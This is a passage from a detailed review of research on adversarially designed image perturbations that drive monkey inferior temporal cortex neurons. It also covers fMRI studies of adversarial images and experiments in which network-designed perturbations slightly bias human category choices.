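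Gaziv and colleagues tried to estimate how much errors in fitting the readout alone weaken an attack. In a simulation, they replaced the monkey with units from the same network that served as their guide model, so the guide had the right internal features and only the readout could be wrong. They fitted the readout on as many pictures as ImageNet contains, which is over a million. The attack's precision, the ratio of intended to unintended effects, was still five times lower than the model had predicted. This suggests that even an almost ideal model of IT would leave a gap between predicted and real effects, although precision is not the same quantity as adversarial sensitivity.

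The reply defends the title's claim only against the objection that the attack on the brain was too weak for a fair comparison. The lower bound applies to the pooled response of a site, so if pooling exaggerates the sensitivity of single neurons, a stronger attack on the site would not correct the error. A stronger attack also would not fix a comparison with the wrong layer, or show that findings about units hold for a readout.

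If IT sites are more sensitive than measured, their tenfold advantage over standard networks is an upper bound, and the real advantage might be fivefold or even twofold. The data are compatible with IT being much less stable than its reputation suggests, and they set no lower limit on its stability. People who cite the paper as evidence that the brain is more stable than ordinary networks are relying on the number that better attacks are most likely to reduce.

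### Later experiments

The first part of the result, that small designed changes strongly affect IT sites, has held up. Gaziv and colleagues, from the same laboratory, designed perturbations with a robust ResNet-50 and layer 4.0 and tested them on three monkeys. In one experiment with 50 photographs, they tried to raise the firing of three chosen sites, one at a time. The average increases were 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 times the spread of each site's normal responses. The most responsive of the three fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for the unaltered photographs and averaged 514 for the perturbed ones.

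These numbers cannot be compared directly with those of Guo and colleagues, because the perturbations had no fixed pixel budget. The experiment also focused on increasing firing, after the model predicted weaker effects for attempts to reduce it. One likely reason is that firing cannot drop below zero, so a site that barely responds to a picture can decrease its firing only slightly. Adversarial sensitivity is the larger of the two effects, so it does not show this asymmetry.

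A separate group at Harvard found that control over IT firing depends heavily on the model used to design the images. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted encoding models based on a standard and a robust ResNet-50, which predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. They then used each model to design images meant to drive a site to specified levels of firing. The robust model's images did this precisely, while the standard model's images gave far weaker control. An experimenter who had used only the standard model might have concluded that IT responses are very stable, and the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the mistake. A talk at the *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) described the same approach in five macaques, with recordings from V3, V4 and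 IT and encoding models based on ten networks.

None of these experiments repeated the comparison with network units, so the claim in the paper's title still rests on the original 21 sites. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how neuroscience might make AI safer, cites the paper, among others, for the statement that primates "are not sensitive to adversarial examples", which is close to the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. The survey also calls for measurements of how adversarial images affect successive stages of the visual system. These would show whether the sensitivity of IT builds up gradually from V1 or appears late.

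There is even less evidence for human brains. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) applied similar attacks to models fitted to human brain scans, and noted that how such patterns affect the brain responses themselves is still unknown. A scanner averages over tens of thousands of neurons at each point, so a scan might miss changes as specific as those the electrodes detected in monkeys.

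## Steering a pattern of activity across several neural sites

A perturbation that drives one IT site may also drive its neighbours, or even raise activity everywhere, and a recording from that site alone can't show whether it did. In a harder test in 2025, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues chose a pattern of change across about ten sites in monkey IT, designed perturbations to produce it, and measured both the intended and unintended changes.

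### Intended and unintended change

The responses of n sites to a picture x can serve as the coordinates of a point, f(x). A perturbation δ moves this point to f(x + δ). Write Δ for the move. The target direction, u, is an arrow of length 1 that specifies the wanted pattern. It might point along the axis of one site, or halfway between the axes of two sites if both should rise equally. Two numbers describe the result:

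intended change: D = Δ · u

unintended change: O = ‖Δ − D u‖ / √(n − 1)

D is the distance moved along the arrow. Subtracting the movement along the arrow from Δ leaves the part at right angles to it, which can spread across n − 1 directions. Dividing the length of this remaining part by √(n − 1) gives the typical change per direction, which is easier to compare with D.

Suppose an experimenter wants sites A and B to rise equally, so u = (0.71, 0.71), and a perturbation raises A by 3 units and B by 1. The intended change is 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1, or about 2.8, which corresponds to a rise of 2 at each site. The unintended change is the remainder, +1 at A and −1 at B, which has a length of about 1.4. The ratio of intended to unintended change is therefore 2 to 1. A perturbation that raised both sites by 2 would produce the same intended change and no unintended change.

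One unit is the standard deviation of responses to ordinary photographs, and about four units span the range from the weakest usual response to the strongest. Gaziv and colleagues transformed the coordinates to remove correlations between sites. If two sites have a correlation of 0.6, raising both by one standard deviation counts as a move of 1.1 units. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount counts as 2.2 units, because ordinary pictures rarely have that effect. Some experiments used a simpler scaling to design the perturbations, but the conclusions barely depended on which scaling was used.

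The search for a perturbation minimizes

(1 − D/1000)² + 1,000,000 × max(0, O − b).

The first term always falls as the intended change grows, because its target of 1,000 standard deviations is far out of reach. The second term is zero as long as the unintended change stays within an allowance, b, and very large beyond it. With b = 0.5, the penalty would be about 900,000 for the uneven perturbation in the example and zero for the even one. Gaziv and colleagues set b between 0.1 and 0.5, since the model predicted that a larger allowance would permit a larger intended change. They typically ran the search for 5,000 gradient steps.

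### Two days of recording

The team ran six experiments on three monkeys, each with two or three 96-electrode arrays in IT. They chose about ten of these electrode sites per experiment, mainly those that responded most consistently to repeats of the same picture.

On the first day, a monkey saw each of 10,000 to 11,000 photographs twice, for a fifth of a second each time. The team used the responses to fit a readout from the robust ResNet-50 and kept another 1,000 photographs to test it. After correction for noise in the recordings, the resulting models' average accuracy on those photographs ranged from 0.65 to 0.79, where 1 would be perfect.

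The team then designed the perturbations and showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures in random order on the second day, typically 40 times each. Repeats matter more here than in a single-site experiment because noise makes every site's response appear to change a little, which adds to the measured side effect even if the real effect is perfectly precise. Gaziv and colleagues estimated the noise's contribution and subtracted it.

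### A separate perturbation for every photograph

Gaziv and colleagues used the model to test whether a single perturbation could shift IT activity in the target direction for every photograph, which would be much simpler than designing one for each. They added a penalty for differences between the perturbations of different photographs. As they strengthened the penalty, the predicted shift in the target direction shrank and eventually vanished.

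In a deep network, the effect of a pixel change depends on which units the rest of the picture has already activated, so a pattern that raises the output for one photograph can leave it unchanged or lower it for another. This would not happen if the response were a fixed weighted sum of pixel values, w · x, because adding a pattern δ would then change it by w · δ for every picture. Real neurons probably behave like the deep network, but the team did not show fixed patterns to the monkeys.

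Ordinary photo editing also did poorly. The team applied seven Adobe Photoshop enhancements, many of which adapt to the picture, and ran the edited images through the model. The model predicted that the intended changes would generally be much smaller than with the designed perturbations, and that the side effects would be larger.

### How closely the activity followed the target

The first of the six experiments was the single-site test, with average rises of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations. The next four used target directions that usually involved several sites, with a typical intended change of 2.7 standard deviations.

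The smaller figure is partly due to geometry. A unit vector that raises five coordinates equally has an entry of 1/√5 for each, so a move of 2.7 along it raises each by only 1.2. Moderate changes at several sites together still produce a combination of responses that ordinary photographs rarely evoke.

Gaziv and colleagues drew the directions, which they described as arbitrary, from a limited pool. They considered every way of raising one to five of the ten coordinates equally while leaving the rest unchanged, which gives 637 directions. None of these raised one coordinate while lowering another. In three of the four experiments, the team tested the eight directions for which the model predicted the largest changes and the two for which it predicted the smallest. Only in the fourth did they sample evenly across the model's ranking. The average of 2.7 therefore comes mostly from directions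 for which the model had predicted large changes.

For a single photograph, the intended change was on average 2.6 times the unintended change per direction. With ten sites, there are nine unintended directions. An intended change of 2.7 therefore implies an unintended change of about 1.0 per direction, or 3.1 with all nine combined. The population's activity moved slightly further in unintended directions than along the target direction, at an angle of about 49 degrees to the target. A random move in ten dimensions would on average be at a right angle to the target, so the perturbations clearly steered the activity, though imprecisely.

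The ratio rose to 4.9 to 1 when the team averaged the responses to different photographs perturbed for the same target, because the sideways changes vary from photograph to photograph and partly cancel, while the intended changes all point the same way. With ten sites, the angle falls to about 31 degrees. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that a brain area receiving signals from IT would in effect do this averaging if it combined them over one or two seconds, which is long enough for five to ten glances.

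Averaging over more photographs would probably bring smaller gains. If the sideways changes were independent, averaging over five photographs would raise the ratio to 5.8, and ten would raise it to 8.2. The observed ratio was 4.9, so between a tenth and a fifth of the squared sideways change is probably common to all photographs. On that rough estimate, the ratio would level off at 6 to 8, no matter how many photographs the monkey saw.

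### An imitation of natural viewing

In the last experiment, the team replaced isolated photographs with sequences that imitated how the eye jumps around a scene. They photographed twelve scenes with a smartphone and cut eight pieces from each. Each piece appeared for about 180 milliseconds, with 20 milliseconds between pieces, so a scene lasted 1.6 seconds.

The team used the MIT logo as the target. They divided it into eleven columns and treated each column as a target direction for a population with six coordinates. For every scene, they made one unaltered sequence and one perturbed sequence per column. When they plotted the measured changes side by side as a heat map, the logo was clearly recognizable. The typical intended change was 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for ordinary laboratory presentation in the same analysis.

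Each column of the logo came from a different set of sequences, and the researchers then assembled the columns, so the whole logo never appeared in the monkey's brain at once. That would have taken 91 sites. The demonstration shows that the method can produce eleven different patterns in the same small population against a changing background. It is less informative about free viewing, because the order of the pieces was fixed and the team could compute every perturbation beforehand.

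### The gap between prediction and measurement

The measured effects were less precise than the model had predicted, and some imprecision is unavoidable even in the model. When Gaziv and colleagues allowed no side effects, the search found no perturbation that worked, and they put the best ratio the model could predict at below 10 to 1. They attribute this to links between sites, since a picture that changes activity at one site will often change it at others that respond to similar features.

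The measured ratio of 2.6 to 1 is well below that ceiling, and the unintended change of about 1.0 per direction is at least twice the allowance, which was at most 0.5. This is expected because the search can cancel only the side effects that the model predicts. Any error in the model of how a site responds goes uncorrected.

Gaziv and colleagues offer three possible causes:

- Each monkey's visual system may have peculiarities that no single network can capture.
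- The robust ResNet-50 may be a wrong model of the ventral stream, even if all monkeys are alike.
- The fitted readout may connect the network's features to the recorded sites inaccurately.

They examined only the readout, using a simulated monkey built from the guide model's own units, where the ratio was a fifth of the predicted value. In the real monkeys, the predicted ratio was below 10 and the measured ratio was 2.6, a drop of less than fourfold. Errors in the readout could therefore explain the entire gap, so the gap alone is not evidence that the network is a poor model of IT.

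The simulation doesn't rule out the network as a cause of the lost precision, though. Oddly, precision fell less in real monkeys, where all three problems could occur, than in the artificial one, where only one could. This may be because the artificial sites were single network units, while each real electrode pooled signals from several neurons, which may have been easier to predict.

The Harvard experiments provide better evidence that the choice of network matters, because a robust network controlled IT sites far better than an equally predictive standard one. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They altered ten photographs in eleven steps, from images that should suppress a site to images that should excite it, and tested the five most reliable sites in each of two monkeys.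 The correlation between intended and measured firing was 0.86 in one monkey and 0.71 in the other with the robust network, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 with the standard network.

Prince and colleagues also designed images for which one of the two models predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. Both models used the same data and fitting method, so the difference must come from the networks' features. The advantage extends beyond one network design. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* lists an adversarially trained vision transformer, which has a very different structure, alongside the robust ResNet among the models that controlled neurons most consistently.

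The Harvard group built on this result in 2026. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) treats the mismatch between predicting neurons and controlling them as a problem in the theory of regression, the method used to fit the readout. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a way to tell apart models that otherwise look equally good, using sweeps of images meant to drive a neuron through eleven firing rates, some far beyond its usual range. These tests concern how well a model controls the neuron it targets. They support using robust networks as guide models, but they don't check whether a perturbation can change activity at a chosen group of sites while leaving the others largely unchanged.

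### Ten sites among ten million neurons

Gaziv and colleagues controlled about ten sites at a time in IT, which contains roughly ten million neurons. The search limited side effects only at those sites, so a perturbation that looked precise in the recordings may have changed the activity of millions of unrecorded neurons. The paper's abstract refers to interventions at the resolution of individual neurons, but each electrode generally recorded several neurons.

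Controlling a larger population may be much harder. A picture has so many adjustable pixel values that ten requirements still leave the search many options. Gaziv and colleagues cite estimates that IT activity varies in at least 1,000 independent ways. Specifying all of them would impose at least a hundred times as many requirements on the same picture, and the readout would need to be accurate for each one. The team names larger populations as a subject for future work.

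The team focused on raising firing, which also limits the patterns an experimenter can produce, because many natural differences between pictures make some neurons fire more and others less.

Gaziv and colleagues did not ask the monkeys to report anything, so the recordings can't show whether the perturbations changed what the animals saw. They also judged the visibility of the perturbations only by eye. Because they set no pixel budget, a formal test matters more than it would with a small fixed one.

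### Glasses and treatment

Despite these limits, Gaziv and colleagues suggest a medical use. IT sends signals to regions involved in emotion and decision-making, such as the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. The team speculates that subtle image perturbations could influence those regions without disturbing ordinary vision. A screen could deliver them, or augmented-reality glasses that alter the wearer's view in real time.

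Brain Research Foundation's *Using Computer Models of the Neural Mechanisms of Visual Processing* (2024) describes a grant to James DiCarlo, the senior researcher on the project, for work towards treating depression and anxiety. A patient would watch a sequence of designed images at a prescribed frequency. The plan is to test the idea on animals and, if it succeeds, on people. Stony Brook University's *AI-derived Mechanisms of Human Vision* (2026), the abstract of a March 2026 lecture by DiCarlo, still presents the link to mood as a possibility.

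In a related study from the same laboratory, *an image computable characterization of the non conditioned linkage of visual drive*, Peter, Kim and DiCarlo (2026) modelled how sites in the monkey amygdala respond to pictures. Some of the visually selective sites also signalled valence, meaning whether something is good or bad for the animal. The models predicted which pictures tended to drive the positive sites and which the negative ones. A designer could therefore target amygdala sites in the same way as IT sites, but briefly changing their firing is very different from producing a lasting change in mood.

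The glasses would face two practical problems. First, a fixed filter is predicted not to work, so they would need a new perturbation every time the eyes moved. A glance lasts about 200 milliseconds, so running 5,000 gradient steps in that time would leave 40 microseconds per step, far less than a network the size of ResNet-50 needs. A faster method, such as training another network to produce the perturbation in a single pass, might solve this. Second, the team fitted the readout separately for each monkey using electrodes implanted in its brain. Patients who want a noninvasive treatment will not have such electrodes, so the designers would have to fit the model to coarser measurements, such as brain scans, or use a readout fitted to someone else.

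## Whether a change in neural response is also a change in judgement

Activity in IT is thought to underlie what a primate recognizes, but the recordings from monkey IT are hard to reconcile with what people notice. Guo and colleagues changed the firing of IT sites with perturbations that people could not detect at a glance, and Gaziv and colleagues pushed sites beyond their usual range of responses with changes that looked nearly imperceptible. Even at ε = 10, when a perturbed picture of a dog could drive a site harder than the categories that normally drove it most, Guo and colleagues noticed that the picture usually looked nothing like those categories.

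### Two kinds of sensitivity

Guo and colleagues measured neural sensitivity, which neither implies nor is implied by perceptual sensitivity. Perceptual sensitivity is how much a perturbation within a given size limit can change what a viewer reports, such as whether two pictures differ or which category a picture belongs to.

Suppose a judgement depends on a weighted sum of neural responses, w · r, with the weights scaled so that w has length 1. A perturbation that changes the responses by Δ changes the sum by w · Δ. If two neurons have equal weights and one rises by as much as the other falls, the sum stays the same, however large the changes are. In a population that varies in d independent ways, only about 1/√d of the length of a random change typically lies along w. If d is 1,000, the low estimate for IT, a random shift of three standard deviations typically changes the sum by only about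 0.1 standard deviations.

A viewer's judgement can also change when the change in each neuron is too small to measure easily. If 400 neurons with equal weights each respond more strongly by a tenth of their trial-to-trial noise, and that noise is independent, the summed signal rises by twice the noise in the sum. A viewer could often detect that rise in one look. An experimenter recording from one of these neurons would need about 800 showings of each picture to find a shift of two standard errors.

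Repetition may also explain part of the puzzle. Guo and colleagues averaged neural responses over many pictures and at least two showings of each, while people judged each pair after a single brief look. Noise in a single viewing can hide a neural change that is reliable on average.

IT sites responded to perturbations that people could not detect, so a model that ignored those perturbations would mispredict the sites' responses. Researchers sometimes assume that neural responses and perception are sensitive to the same perturbations. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, for example, argues that if people cannot see a perturbation, a good model of brain responses should not change its predictions either. This assumption may be safer for brain scans, which average over many neurons.

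### The same pictures shown to monkey neurons and to people

Yuan and colleagues measured both kinds of sensitivity with the same pictures. They recorded from face patches, regions of IT whose neurons respond strongly to faces, in two monkeys, and asked people online to categorize the pictures. They tried to make human faces look like monkey faces, monkey faces look like human faces, and brown noise, a random texture dominated by coarse patterns, look like a human face. They compared four kinds of method:

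- Interpolation blended each picture with the closest of 250 pictures from the target category. In one version, the team first shifted, rotated or stretched the target to improve the fit.
- CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of picture into another, produced a target version of each picture, which the team then blended with the original.
- The ensemble attack searched for perturbations that fooled 14 standard networks at once.
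- The gray-box attack searched an encoding model of monkey neurons. Its main version, the pattern method, looked for a picture that the model predicted would evoke the average response to the target category.

The encoding model combined a standard ResNet-101 with a readout fitted to the responses of 22 face-patch neurons in one monkey to about 1,000 pictures of objects. According to the paper's results section, the model explained about 40% of the variance for pictures not used in the fitting. The average correlation in the methods section is 0.4, which would mean only 16% unless one of the figures includes a correction for noise. The team fitted the model once, whereas Guo and colleagues retrained theirs after each day's attacks.

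Yuan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a picture's category from the neurons' responses, using responses to unaltered pictures. The classifiers correctly distinguished new human faces from new monkey faces about 98% of the time. A perturbation succeeded on the neurons if the classifiers assigned the altered picture to the target category, and on people if the people viewing it chose that category. Four or five people judged each picture, which stayed on the screen for at least a second. As controls, the team degraded pictures by the same amount, for example by blurring them, or turned a designed perturbation upside down before adding it.

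| Intended change | Best result on neurons | Best result on people | Best control, neurons | Best control, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% (CycleGAN) | 64% (pattern method) | 16% | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% (aligned interpolation) | 77% (aligned interpolation) | High for most kinds of degradation | 31% |
| Noise to human face | 91% (aligned interpolation) | 94% (plain interpolation) | 16% | 18% |

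These figures are for the largest budget, an MSE of 800. A more elaborate method beat interpolation only in the human-to-monkey direction. The neural result for that direction is weak because the CycleGAN perturbation worked almost as well upside down, with no statistically significant difference. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the neurons responded to monkey-face features that remained in the inverted patterns. They consider the neural result for monkey-to-human changes uninterpretable because merely degrading a monkey face often made the classifiers label it human. Turning noise into a face was easy, perhaps because people readily see faces in random patterns and the instructions told them to look for faces.

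The ensemble attack had almost no effect on the neurons and was generally ineffective on people. On the networks, it reached 50% success at an MSE of 2.1 for human-to-monkey changes and 4.3 for monkey-to-human changes. On people, the best methods reached 50% success at MSEs of 750 and 550, respectively. Turning noise into a face took a much larger change on the networks, an MSE of 5,310, partly because the test was stricter and required the face category to beat a thousand others.

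Yuan and colleagues also compared how far each perturbation moved the neural response towards the target category with the share of people who chose that category. The correlation across individual pictures was above 0.24 for all three kinds of change, which was as high as it could be given how much individual monkeys and people differed from each other. That limit is low if a correlation of about 0.24 can reach it. The data therefore show no detectable disagreement between neurons and people, which is weaker than showing that they agree closely.

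The pattern method produced the opposite of the original puzzle, changing people's answers for 64% of the human faces but the neural classification for only 19%. The classifiers used a small sample of neurons from two face patches, so they may have missed changes elsewhere. Monkeys may also need more evidence than people do before they treat a face as belonging to their own species. Even so, a model of monkey neurons helped to design pictures that changed human answers more than any interpolation did.

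The perturbations were large, though, with an L2 norm of about 43 at the largest budget, and people who answered "monkey" may have been correctly describing a face that now had monkey features. The experiment shows that neural responses and judgements tend to change together when a large perturbation targets a category, but it cannot explain why people miss much smaller perturbations that target a single site.

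### Ordinary adversarial images in the brain scanner

Two groups used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to study how the human cortex responds to perturbations designed to make networks misclassify images. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks and humans* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019), 14 people viewed 48 pictures of faces and objects in four versions: unaltered, with random noise, and with perturbations from each of two white-box attacks that made a standard network classify the pictures as "gibbon". They pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same broad class, living or non-living, as the one before. Average accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% for every version and did not differ significantly between versions.

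The brain's responses differed slightly between the versions of the pictures. For each pair of pictures, Han and colleagues compared how similar the brain's two responses were with how similar the network's were. By this measure, the brain's responses to the white-box pictures resembled the network's responses to the unaltered pictures, but the brain's responses to the unaltered pictures did not. The researchers concluded that the visual cortex may register adversarial noise without the viewer noticing, and that a mechanism higher in the visual pathway may correct for it.

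There is little evidence for such a mechanism. If the scans were sensitive enough, they should have shown the resemblance for the unaltered pictures too, since other studies have often found it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the signal was weak. The task was also too easy to reveal most mistakes. Half the pictures were human or animal faces, and anyone who mistook one of them for a gibbon would still have given the right answer, "living".

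Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks and the Human Brain*, scanned three people, one of them an author, as they viewed three sets of 40 images. The first set contained photographs, and the second contained faintly perturbed versions that AlexNet, an early image classifier, misclassified. The third contained patterns that look like noise to people but that AlexNet assigned to the photographs' categories with over 99% confidence. In every visual area examined, from V1 to the lateral occipital cortex, the similarities among brain responses to the original photographs were matched much better by those for the perturbed photographs than by those for the noise patterns. Encoding models fitted to the original photographs also predicted brain responses to the perturbed photographs, but mostly failed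 on the noise patterns.

The brain's responses therefore matched what people see, while AlexNet's final output did not. But the perturbed photographs also had nearly the same pixels as the originals, so a system that only registered pixels would show the same pattern. This explanation is plausible because the effect also appeared in V1, which mainly detects edges. AlexNet's inner layers resembled the brain in this respect. The noise patterns matched the original photographs better than the perturbed photographs did only at the output, not in any of the first seven layers.

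Both studies are consistent with the finding by Yuan and colleagues that ordinary attacks on networks have little effect on primates. Neither used perturbations designed to change brain responses, so they provide little evidence about why people overlook changes that strongly affect IT.

### Changing IT activity directly

Stimulation experiments, which change IT activity without relying on a picture, provide evidence against one possible explanation for stable perception, that IT activity matters less than researchers think. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024), Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues used a virus to make IT neurons in two monkeys sensitive to light, and implanted an array of LEDs that could activate about a cubic millimetre of tissue. On every trial, the picture on the screen changed for 150 milliseconds, and on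 half the trials an LED switched on at the same time. The monkeys earned a reward for correctly reporting whether they had been stimulated.

A computer tracked which picture changes led to false reports of stimulation and used those changes to generate new ones. After tens of thousands of trials, it produced pictures that made the monkeys report stimulation about 70% of the time when there was none, even though they missed a reward each time they were wrong. Random picture changes led to false reports only about 3% to 6% of the time. Stronger light led to larger changes in the final pictures, as one would expect if those pictures reproduced what stimulation looked like to the monkey.

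Stimulating the same place produced different distortions depending on which picture the monkey was viewing, and these distortions had no obvious element in common. Shahbazi and colleagues take this as evidence against the labelled-line hypothesis that activating a neuron always adds its preferred feature to what the animal sees. A neuron's preferred picture shows what makes it fire, but not how the rest of the brain interprets that firing.

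A human case fits the labelled-line hypothesis better. When doctors stimulated a face-selective region in a patient with epilepsy, he reported faces superimposed on whatever he was looking at, according to Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior*. Face regions may work differently from the sites stimulated in the monkeys. Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptography of face neurons*, have since extended the picture-matching method to face neurons.

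Mehrer and colleagues used a network with a simulated cortical surface to choose where to apply electrical pulses in two monkeys while the animals decided which of two pictures matched a sample. In the first experiment, the predicted and measured shifts in choice correlated at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, but the average shift towards the target was not significant. In the second, with one monkey, the average shift was significant (p = 0.043), but the correlation was only 0.09. The team did not compare the chosen sites with random ones, so the results are weak evidence that the model's guidance helped.

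Perceptography is stronger evidence that monkeys notice at least some changes in IT activity. But an LED drives many neighbouring neurons at once, in combinations that a slightly altered picture may never produce, so monkeys might not notice an image perturbation that changes the response at one recorded site.

### Four explanations of the puzzle

Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that an unknown mechanism corrects errors, either across the IT population or in a later area. Gaziv and colleagues add that many differences in IT activity may not affect perception. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a small perturbation designed to push the whole IT population towards the wrong category.

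| Explanation | IT population | Viewer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Correction across the population | Stays near the right category, though single sites change | Stable |
| Correction in a later area | Moves to the wrong category | Stable |
| Differences that perception ignores | Can move to the wrong category, unlike under most single-site attacks | Changes |
| Recognition less stable than assumed | Moves to the wrong category | Changes |

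The last two explanations are compatible and make the same prediction here. They make different predictions about attacks on single sites, which should have little effect on perception if the third explanation is right. An experimenter could test all four explanations by recording from a monkey's IT while the monkey reports what it sees. So far, most studies have compared neural responses in monkeys with judgements by people.

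If many neurons carry the same information, the others can compensate for one that responds wrongly. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, found that this redundancy increased among V4 neurons as monkeys learned to tell pictures apart. Redundancy protects the judgement when a perturbation affects a few neurons, but not when it shifts all their responses in the same way. No one knows whether IT has enough redundancy to resist a perturbation aimed at the whole population.

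Neurons in IT could also correct each other by exchanging signals through recurrent connections after the first response. If so, the response should look wrong at first and recover later. Yuan and colleagues examined responses in 10-millisecond steps and found no consistent sign that the ensemble attack worked better early on. But that attack barely affected IT at any time, so there was little to correct. *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, a 2026 conference abstract, considers whether recurrent activity suppresses stimulation when the screen is blank, which is when monkeys detect it worst. Such suppression would not explain why perception is stable while a monkey looks at a picture.

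*Correction in a later area.* A later area can correct an error only if something reveals it, such as an unusual pattern in IT or a signal that reaches the area by another route. Gaziv and colleagues drove IT into states that ordinary pictures rarely produce, so the error may be detectable. If a later area corrects it, a classifier reading IT should make more mistakes than the viewer. But in the human-to-monkey test by Yuan and colleagues, the viewers' answers changed far more often than the classifiers' did. This result doesn't support later correction, though it compares different species. The scans by Han and colleagues add little evidence.

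*Differences that do not affect perception.* Gaziv and colleagues use the term *degeneracy* for the idea that many different states of IT may correspond to nearly the same percept. They compare it with metamers, physically different stimuli that look the same. On this view, the perturbation mostly changes aspects of the activity that do not affect what the viewer sees, so there is no error to correct. This explanation fits attacks on single sites particularly well, because the search is designed to change one site's firing, regardless of category. It also explains how a site can fire above its usual maximum while the picture still looks like a dog.

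However, degeneracy has to explain more than missed changes of category, because at ε = 1 the people tested by Guo and colleagues missed differences of any kind. Perceptography also shows that monkeys notice some unusual states of IT. Gaziv and colleagues did not test perception, so degeneracy is for now only a plausible interpretation of their results.

*Recognition may be less stable than assumed.* Nobody had searched for the worst perturbation of human judgement as thoroughly as Guo and colleagues searched for the worst perturbation of IT sites. They propose using the same cycle of attack and retraining, with people's answers in place of spike counts. Yuan and colleagues changed most answers in the human-to-monkey direction without such retraining. With their best method, changing half of the answers took an L2 norm of about 42, roughly ten times the norm at which single sites lost their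 category preference. A weaker guide model may explain some of that gap. Veerabadran and colleagues found slight biases in people's choices with much smaller perturbations, and in 2023 Gaziv and colleagues changed most category reports at a norm of 30, using robust networks as guides.

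## Slight biases in human choices from perturbations made with standard networks

If human recognition is less stable than it seems, small perturbations should affect people's answers. Perturbations made with standard networks rarely overturn human judgements, for example by making someone answer "cat" who would have answered "omelette". But several experiments have found that they bias choices, so that someone who has to pick between two poor answers picks one of them slightly more often.

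### Why a forced choice reveals a weak preference

When people name a picture freely, a small influence almost never shows in their answers. Suppose a photograph of an omelette gives a viewer more evidence for "omelette" than for "cat", by four standard deviations of the random variation between one look and the next. The viewer will answer "cat" about 3.2 times in 100,000. A perturbation that adds 0.05 standard deviations of evidence for "cat" raises this to 3.9 times in 100,000, and an experimenter would need millions of trials to detect the increase.

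Now suppose that the viewer sees the omelette with and without the perturbation and has to say which version looks more like a cat. Both look equally like an omelette, so that evidence no longer determines the answer. If the comparison also has one unit of noise, the viewer will pick the perturbed version 52% of the time. With about 2,500 trials, that rate is two standard errors above chance.

People can have such a preference without being aware of it. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants in their comparisons typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Elsayed and Mozer also cite evidence that people use perceptual signals too weak to give them any confidence.

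A forced choice doesn't show whether people recognized anything. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a ten-way test with an added "Cannot tell" button to help separate lucky guesses from recognition. Reznik and colleagues used a two-category choice but had people mark each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. The main experiments with standard networks did neither, so they measure bias in people's choices but not what people believe they see.

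### Cats and dogs in 63 milliseconds

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues designed perturbations to fool ten standard networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool one that the attacker has never examined. They added a layer to the front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. The layer blurred the picture more towards its edges, by amounts calculated from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. They computed gradients through this blur when searching for perturbations, so details that a viewer's eye could not resolve did not help to fool the networks.

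The 38 participants chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns of 20 milliseconds each. Such brief viewing makes people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small increase in errors is easier to detect. It also limits the time for signals to travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones, a kind of processing the ten networks lacked.

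The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, enough to cause errors simply by degrading the picture. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. The flipped version has the same size and mix of coarse and fine detail, but its parts no longer line up with the parts of the picture. On two networks not used to design the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded on 57% to 89% of pictures and the flipped ones on at most 1.5%.

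People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues reported the same data again in 2023, as their Experiment 1, and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in only 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person working on one pair of categories.

Another condition offered no correct answer. People might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" by up to 40 levels, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the category the perturbation aimed at more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. Poor image quality can't explain this result, since degrading a picture of an aeroplane doesn't make it look more like a dog than a cat. When Elsayed and colleagues split the answers by speed, the bias was significant for quick answers but not for slow ones.

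The rise in errors is harder to interpret. When Veerabadran and colleagues tested 50 people online with pictures of cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. They raised the possibility that upright perturbations, which follow the contours of the picture, may cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while flipped ones cover less important areas.

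That untimed difference of 4.6 points falls within the range estimated for brief viewing, which gives little reason to think that extra time removes the effect. The comparison is rough because the two groups of participants worked under different conditions. In the original paper, Elsayed and colleagues had instead concluded that their images fool people who are short of time but not people who can look as long as they like. They suggested that feedback within the visual system might protect unhurried viewers.

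### Guessing what a machine would say

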